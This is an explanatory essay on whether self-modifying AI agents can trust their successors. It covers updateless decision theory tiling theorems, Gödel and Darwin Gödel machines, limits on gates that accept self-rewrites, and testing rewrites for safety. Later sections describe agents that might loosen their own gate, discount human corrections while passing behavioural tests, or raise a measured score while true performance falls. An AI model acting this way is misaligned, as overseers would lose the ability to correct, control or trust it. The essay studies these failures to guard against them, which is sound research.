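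The best plan is obviously green twice. But suppose that under UDT 1.0 the agent gives a probability of *q* to its pressing red in the other round. Pressing red now is worth 5*q*, and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *q*), so it will press red if *q* is more than two thirds. It may do this in both rounds and end up with $5. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible plans, which are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and picks green twice. (If the two rounds looked exactly alike to the agent, UDT 1.0 would also press green, because one response would then cover both.)

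### Trust as leaving another agent alone

Demski and colleagues use updateless agents to study self-trust. They say that one agent trusts another, relative to a set of possible modifications, if it doesn't prefer to make any of them to the other agent when given the chance. The two agents may be the same machine at different times, and a property of the machine tiles if the machine at earlier times trusts itself at later ones. Causal decision theory fails to tile in Newcomb's problem because a machine using it would prefer at noon to change what it will do at one o'clock.

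This kind of trust is weaker than trust between friends. It requires only the belief that no available change would be an improvement, not that the other agent is wise or good. The definition also applies to people and machines. An AI system that trusted its operators in this sense would not want to interfere when they tried to switch it off.

To compare rewriting with not rewriting, Demski and colleagues need a way to say when two policies produce the same outward behaviour. Suppose that on Monday the forest program can rewrite itself so that it will run its pumps whenever it sees smoke. It could instead go through the same outward motions on Monday without changing any code, and still run its pumps whenever it sees smoke. Demski and colleagues give the example of a robot that only pretends to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. They define the effective policy by replacing every self-modification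 in a policy with a pretended one and adding the responses that the real one would have forced. They assume that this procedure always ends and gives a single result, which excludes modifications that change earlier choices.

They also assume that the world is fair. How well a policy does must depend only on its effective policy:

If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(*u* | π₁) = E(*u* | π₂)

It is fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could have walked another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Any theorem about self-trust needs some such assumption, because the world might otherwise reward agents for rewriting themselves. The paperclip machine's supplier is a borderline case. He is fair if he only wants to know whether the machine will pay its bill, in which case an updateless machine can get its steel without changing its code, but he is unfair if he insists on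 seeing a particular goal in the code.

The assumption also excludes some ordinary reasons for an agent to rewrite itself. A program that took exactly the same actions using half the electricity would have the same effective policy, but a real machine might well prefer to run it.

### Two theorems that come too easily

The first theorem is that in a fair world, an agent that follows UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself. To prove it, take any policy π that involves a rewrite. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains no self-modification, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). This means π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by fairness they have the same expected utility. The agent therefore always has an equally good policy without a rewrite.

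Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying. The agent settles everything in one huge comparison, so no later decision remains for it to trust. Nobody could build such an agent either, because even a program with 20 on/off sensors and only two possible responses to each reading would have to compare a number of policies more than 300,000 digits long. The theorem therefore violates the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without working out in advance what it will do.

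UDT 1.0 is more promising because it leaves each choice until it arises. But it will sometimes want to rewrite itself, as the buttons show. Suppose that in the first round the agent is 90 per cent sure that it will press red in the second, and that it can rewrite itself to press green then:

Press red: 0.9 × $5 = $4.50
Press green: 0.1 × $10 = $1
Press green and rewrite: $10

The second theorem avoids such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. If a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent will actually follow, then each of its responses, taken alone, must also look at least as good as the agent's actual response. The button case violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the best policy, but a single green press looks worse than a single red one.

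With this assumption, the proof is again short. Suppose the agent strictly preferred to rewrite itself on observing *o*. By fairness, its effective policy is as good as its actual one. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's response to *o* must look at least as good as the rewrite. But that response involves no rewriting, so the agent didn't strictly prefer the rewrite.

The agent trusts itself mainly because the theorem assumes that it is never stuck with a bad plan that it could escape only by changing several responses at once. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They wanted the trust to come from the agent's understanding of how it makes decisions.

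### A proof in which the agent reasons about its own rule

The third theorem comes closer to this. Suppose the forest program can spend the morning patrolling or standing idle. If it sees smoke in the afternoon, it can call the rangers or run its pumps. It expects the following values, all in terms of its present concern for birds:

| Morning | Call the rangers | Run the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 10 | 7 |
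| Stand idle | 6 | 4 |

It has a third option for the morning, which is to stand idle while rewriting itself so that it will run the pumps if it sees smoke. The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. Limited Self-Modification: each rewrite changes the response to just one other observation, and can't force a further rewrite.
2. Fine-Grained Fairness: a rewrite is worth the same as going through the same outward motions and later giving the new response unforced.
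3. Faith in Joint Argmax: "argmax" is the mathematicians' word for whichever option scores highest. If the program supposes only that its afternoon response will be the one from the best pair in the table, without being told which that is, it must expect at least as much as the best pair is worth.
4. Action Coordination: the program is certain that the afternoon response that looks best on its own is also the one in the best pair.
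5. Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the program is certain that it will choose in the afternoon by maximising expected utility, as UDT 1.0 requires. It need not know what it will choose.

The proof starts from the value of the rewrite and never goes down:

1. The rewrite is worth the same as standing idle and then running the pumps, which is 4. This follows from Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. That is no more than the value of the best morning action if the program will run its pumps later, which is 7, for patrolling.
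3. That is no more than the value of the best pair, which is 10.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, that is no more than the value of the best morning action on the supposition that the afternoon response will come from the best pair, whichever that is.
5. By Action Coordination, this equals the value of the best morning action on the supposition that the program will give whichever afternoon response looks best on its own.
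6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the program is already certain that it will do that. The supposition adds nothing, so the figure is just the value of the best morning action.

The rewrite therefore can't be worth more than the best morning action that leaves the code unchanged. The same steps work for any table and for any rewrite that changes one response.

The program uses only information about how it will choose, so it never has to predict that it will call the rangers. Deep Blue's programmers similarly relied on knowing how Deep Blue searched for moves. The program also avoids the obstacle that stopped the proof-based program, because it compares expected values.

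All three theorems rule out only a strict preference for self-rewriting. Suppose the program could patrol and at the same time rewrite itself to call the rangers. This would be worth 10, the same as patrolling and leaving the afternoon to its later self, so it might do either. If its estimates are right, it loses nothing by rewriting itself. But an engineer who wants her program to keep its present code would have to add something to break the tie.

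### What the agent has to know already

Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches and acknowledge their limits. The most obvious limit is that the proof assumes each rewrite changes a single response, whereas the engineer's offer to improve the forest program's forecasts would change what it does on millions of readings. The researchers expect that the assumption could be much weaker, but the current proof doesn't cover the rewrites people are worried about.

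Faith in Joint Argmax is a stranger requirement, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. An agent may overestimate how good its later choice will be, but it must never expect that choice to be worse than the best option.

Suppose the program has worked out this morning that calling the rangers would be best, but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its calculation will go wrong this afternoon and that it will run the pumps. Patrolling is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4. Patrolling while rewriting itself to call the rangers is worth 10, so it will prefer to rewrite itself. This is a sensible precaution, and Amelia might do the same if she could fix her fuel decision on the ground before climbing to 11,000 feet. But the program's doubt breaks the theorem's assumption. The theorem shows that an agent can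 rely on its later reasoning if it is already sure that this reasoning will find the best option, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether to be sure.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this assumption by allowing the agent's expectation to fall short of the best pair's value by some amount ε, and shows that the rest of the proof does not increase this shortfall. In the example, ε is 0.6, and the program prefers the rewrite by no more than 0.6. The paper then considers an agent that makes the same kind of choice repeatedly and learns from the results. Under further conditions, the average shortfall over all rounds tends to zero.

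That is an improvement, but an average can hide rare mistakes. Suppose the shortfall is 1 on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 on all other days. After 1,024 days there have been 11 bad days, and the average is about 0.01. The average keeps falling towards zero even though the bad days never stop. If an agent can change itself permanently, a mistake on just one of those days may do lasting damage.

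One of the paper's results also requires the agent to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. The agent never has to try a rewrite. Given fairness, it can learn what a rewrite is worth by taking the same actions and choosing the new response without being rewritten. This works if the average result of each combination stays the same over time. That condition might fail if a program managing a forest ignored a fire to see what happened, because the fire could destroy the forest and prevent further trials. The paper keeps the restriction to one response per rewrite, and leaves open what happens if the successor forms its beliefs separately.

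A further difficulty, Demski and colleagues point out, is that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never have seen all the consequences. They expect any realistic theorem about learning agents to have some limit of this kind.

### Committing before one has had time to think

The proof also assumes the agent has unlimited time to calculate. The agent has to form expectations about its own expectations, and no computer could carry out the four researchers' method for doing that without contradiction. Demski and colleagues would like to use a logical inductor instead, but its early prices can be almost anything. Under UDT, an agent does what it would have committed to at the start, which is a poor policy if its opinions then were nearly arbitrary.

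They use a variant of counterfactual mugging to explore what such an agent should do. Omega's coin is biased, and at first every degree of bias is equally likely. You see some practice tosses, which suggest that the coin lands heads 95 per cent of the time. The real toss then comes up heads. If Omega bases its prediction on what you would do after seeing those practice tosses, the expected value of paying is 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50. You should therefore refuse, and would pay only if the chance of heads were below 10/11. If Omega instead considers what you would do after every series of practice tosses you might have seen, the coin counts as fair, and you should pay.

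So an updateless agent should use what it has learned except where others are predicting what it would have done without that knowledge. Demski and colleagues want the same to hold for what an agent learns by thinking. They don't yet know how to achieve this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent has only been calculating. The agent's whole new state of belief could count as the observation, but a full description of that state is a longer sentence than any the agent had an opinion about before. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way to supply the missing opinions. Martín Soto and Demski made an earlier attempt to combine UDT with logical induction, but Demski and colleagues think the resulting version is not very good, and the attempt produced no theorem about self-trust.

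Demski has since tried to strengthen the theorems by letting updateless agents communicate, an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), he reports that his first informal proof was wrong and that he started again several times. *Abram Demski*, a MATS page that describes his work to prospective research fellows, still presents an agent's trust in itself as difficult, though simpler than its trust in another agent.

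### A utility function that never changes

In these theorems, the agent scores everything by a single utility function, *u*, which stays the same over time and under every modification. If the engineer offered to make the forest program care about timber, the model would represent the offer as a list of new responses, such as felling trees the program would have spared. The program would score those responses by their effect on birds and would have no reason to accept.

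The theorems are therefore closely similar to the one that Everitt and colleagues proved about realistic agents. They give conditions under which an agent with a fixed aim would not change its own decisions, but they don't establish whether it ought to want something else. They also give people no reason to trust a paperclip machine that trusts itself, because people would judge its choices by a different utility function.

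An agent that is unsure what matters could represent that uncertainty in its probabilities, as Ines did with her question about plants. An updateless Ines would usually still act on whatever she learned in her year of study.

Suppose Ines's study convinces her that plants matter. Omega, a predictor, then asks her to fell a few old trees, a loss she values at 10. It tells her that if the study had gone the other way, it would have given her timber worth 100, provided she was the sort of person who would agree to this request. Before the study she thought both results equally likely, so agreeing was worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45. An updateless Ines therefore fells the trees for the sake of the view that plants don't matter, which she now thinks is probably false after a year of study.

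This agent has no wish to rewrite herself, because her earlier self would have approved of everything she does. But that approval is based on what she believed before she began to study, and a person who hopes to learn what matters may not want to rely so heavily on her first opinions.

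## Testing a self-modification before adopting it

An agent can run a changed version of itself and learn things it could not have worked out beforehand. Engineers do this with ordinary software when they run an update on test cases and install it only if it passes. A machine that rewrites itself can do the same if it has a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed self-modification before it takes effect.

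Suppose the forest program writes a new version of its code to improve its fire forecasts. The gate runs both versions on records of 200 past fires, and the old version gets 120 right while the new one gets 131. The gate accepts any version that gets at least ten more right, so the new version replaces the old one and writes the next proposal. If the new version had got 125 right, the gate would have kept the old one.

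### From proofs to tests

The Gödel machine, described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), uses a much stricter test. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms about its hardware, code, surroundings and utility function. It looks for a rewrite and a proof that making the rewrite now has a higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged. When it finds both, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

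Carrying on unchanged includes searching for other rewrites, so the proof also shows that adopting this rewrite now is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should set off now.

The machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove, and the Löbian obstacle limits what it can prove about successors that reason as it does. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, add that most changes to an AI system can't be proved helpful in practice. An extra tool might help one language model and hinder another. Their system tests its changes instead.

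The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite this code, but the model stays the same. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent studies its test logs, proposes a new feature and writes a child agent that has it. The child first attempts ten tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents get another 140.

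Any child that runs and can still edit code is added to the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. An agent with a high score and few children is more likely to be chosen as the next parent, but every agent has some chance.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included a tool for replacing a chosen piece of text instead of a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model pick the best.

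Progress soon slowed when Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the original agent write all the changes. Removing the archive also hurt progress, because one bad change then made later improvements harder. The full system's best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. A test that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both ancestors and ended that line.

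The agents seem to have learned more than how to pass one test. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, without having practised on it. This is good evidence of general programming skill, but not of anything the tests didn't measure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if benchmarks don't measure safety, repeated self-improvement could make unwanted behaviour worse.

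A higher score can also make a change look larger than it is. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, compared two ways of repairing small logic programs. One tried possible repairs in a fixed order and needed 1,094 checks on average. The other used each failure to rule out later candidates and needed about ten. Both could eventually solve the same 2,187 problems, but in a test limited to 100 checks per problem, the first would have solved about 5 per cent of them and the second all of them.

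Later systems have changed what the gate measures or what the agent may rewrite. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the long-term prospects of its descendants, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) discusses *Hyperagents*, a 2026 system that can also edit its own self-modification procedure. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm is an older alternative to testing in advance, which Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace to the 1990s in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. It lets a machine change itself first, and later undoes the changes that have not led it to gain reward faster.

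### A candidate that defeats any gate

An ideal gate would always return a decision, and would accept every improvement and nothing else. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no program can do this for every possible candidate. A gate can easily meet part of the requirement by rejecting every candidate, which avoids all bad changes, or by accepting every candidate, which includes all good ones.

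Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, when given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program scores 0 and the proposed replacement works like this:

1. Run the gate on this replacement.
2. If the gate accepts it, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects it, output 1.

The candidate is bad if the gate accepts it and good if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. A theorem by Stephen Kleene about programs that use their own code guarantees that such a candidate exists for every gate that always either accepts or rejects.

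The Gödel machine avoids bad changes by accepting only those it can prove are better, but Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many good ones. To prove that a candidate is better, the machine may first have to prove that the current program will never output 1. No sound proof system can prove this in every case where it is true.

The gate also fails if it only has to return one improvement from a list of proposals, if there is one, rather than judge every candidate. This holds even if the gate can read the proposer's code. The proposer can list one candidate that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, and fill the rest of the list with copies of the current program. If the gate picks that candidate, it has picked a bad one, and if it picks a copy or nothing, it has missed an improvement.

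Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help. Suppose such a gate always reaches a verdict and is right at least two thirds of the time on every candidate. An ordinary program could go through every sequence of tosses the gate might make, calculate the exact chance of acceptance, and accept whenever it was at least a half. That program would be a perfect gate without coins, which is impossible.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. A proposer may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, but they give no reason to think that a person would judge every candidate correctly.

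Much of this resembles Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem nearly restates it. They add an explicit candidate that shows how a proposer could exploit a gate, and they extend the result to searching a list. They also show how to get a reliable gate by restricting the task. They formalised all three theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

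The restriction limits both the number of proposals and the time for writing and running them. Suppose the gate considers 50 proposals, runs each for a million steps, and counts only what happens in that time. It can try them all, so it will find an improvement on this limited score if there is one. The self-defeating candidate no longer works. It would have to run the whole gate, which takes more than a million steps, so it would run out of time and score 0.

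### Rising scores and falling performance

This guarantee covers only the score that the gate measures. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls.

Suppose the forest program has to plan for six kinds of fire. The test allows it one minute for each plan, but in use it can take longer. The original version makes six good plans, each in slightly over a minute, so it scores 0 on the test. Each update speeds up one plan and ruins another:

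| Version | Good plans within a minute (measured score) | Good plans that take longer | Bad plans | All good plans (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates, and the program ends up with half as many good plans as it started with. This can happen even if nobody is trying to fool the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit. With two minutes per plan, the first update would have scored 5 against the original's 6. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the timing of the longer tests.

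The example shows that such drift is possible, not that it is common. It also assumes that a slow plan is as good as a fast one. If the rangers needed every plan within a minute, the measured score would be the right one to use, and all three updates would be improvements.

### Changes that make learning harder

Some changes improve a score by making the agent a less reliable learner. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility-learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. Their example is a program that switches to more complicated formulas whenever this increases its utility on the data it has.

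Suppose the forest program predicts from wind speed alone whether a fire will spread, and has records of ten fires at ten different speeds. A simple rule has one boundary, such as 20 km/h, above which fires spread. The program is allowed to add boundaries whenever they help it match its records. With nine boundaries, it could match any ten outcomes perfectly, even ones decided by coin tosses, so a perfect match would be no evidence that it could predict an eleventh fire.

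Statisticians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which a set of rules can match every possible pattern of outcomes. For rules with up to nine boundaries, it is ten. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the set of all rules it could reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that a number of examples fixed in advance will probably bring the agent close to the best available rule, whatever process produces the examples. An agent without this guarantee may still learn well, as large neural networks often do, but it can't rely on the theorem for assurance that it will.

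The proposed remedy is to adopt a new rule only if it meets two conditions. It must belong to a family whose flexibility the designers limited in advance, and its error rate on separate test data must be lower than the old rule's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is large enough that probably no rule's measured error rate differs from its true error rate by more than ε, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having.

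If ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.01, the measured error has to fall by at least 0.07. Suppose it falls from 0.20 to 0.13. The old rule's true error is then at least 0.17 and the new rule's is at most 0.16, so the true error falls by at least 0.01. If the true error starts at 0.20 and the best rule in the family has a true error of 0.05, the gate can therefore accept at most 15 changes.

The guarantee fails if the agent can loosen the gate, and an agent seeking a higher score may have a reason to loosen it. The designers could make the gate unchangeable, have someone outside enforce it, or require every change to the gate to preserve the limit on flexibility. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem of protecting the gate. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers prevented the agents from changing its archive or its method of choosing parents.

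An agent that modifies itself might also keep its skills but stop learning from correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe an agent that learns from both rewards and people's corrections, but gives the corrections less weight each time it rewrites itself. It could still pass every test of its current behaviour. They propose also testing how much a successor responds to a batch of corrections. This would be especially useful for an agent with mistaken values, because its designers could run the test without knowing which values were wrong.

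### Keeping a program safe over many rounds

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied how safety failures persist when language models repeatedly rewrite a program. They started with correct programs that had to respect users' permissions, and usually asked the models to make the programs more efficient. Before every protected action, a typical program checked that the user still had permission. A more efficient version stored the result and checked again only when the user's access token changed.

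These shortcuts passed all the tests until the experimenters added a condition in which a user could lose permission because of a change elsewhere in the system that did not alter the token. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 then acted without permission. Programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had optimised tended instead to leave permitted work undone. The original programs all remained correct.

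New tests revealed the failures but didn't always stop the unsafe programs from running. The experimenters did 48 runs with the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection code. In 22 of them, ranking programs by their old scores kept an unsafe program in use, even though the archive also contained a correct one. When the experimenters updated the scores and let the search continue, all 48 runs ended with a program that was correct on the main tests, but three of those programs were still unsafe on new combinations of events.

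Rejecting bad proposals was not enough either. In 14 cases, the program in use was already unsafe and both proposed replacements failed the tests, so a gate that kept the current program whenever it rejected the alternatives left an unsafe one running. Reverting to the original program restored safety in all 14. The original was also a better starting point for repairs. After six rounds of editing the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe, compared with one when the models edited the original instead.

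These precautions did not prevent useful improvement. In the main study, full testing from the start produced final programs that were all correct and used over 43 per cent less computing resources on average, not counting those used for testing. But the experimenters had a correct original to return to, and they decided what was permitted.

### When the change would alter the score

The engineer's original offer to the forest program was harder to test, because the rewrite might make it value timber instead of birds. Suppose a gate could run both versions in a perfectly accurate simulation of the next ten years, with these results:

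| Version | Birds | Loads of timber |
|---|---|---|
| Present program | 1,000 | 200 |
| Rewritten program | 600 | 500 |

The gate will reject the rewrite if it counts only birds and accept it if it counts only timber. The engineer could instead give each bird 1 point and each load of timber *w* points. The current program would then score 1,000 + 200*w* and the rewritten one 600 + 500*w*. The gate would accept the rewrite if *w* was above about 1.33, but running the simulation again would not help her choose *w*.

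Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can change its own utility function, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. It therefore judges the change by its present values, whether those are good or bad. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve, but this still requires some way of deciding which evaluators are better.

The program could try the rewrite for a year and then decide whether to keep it. The trial would show whether the forecasts of birds and timber were right. But someone would still have to choose whether to judge it by birds or by timber.
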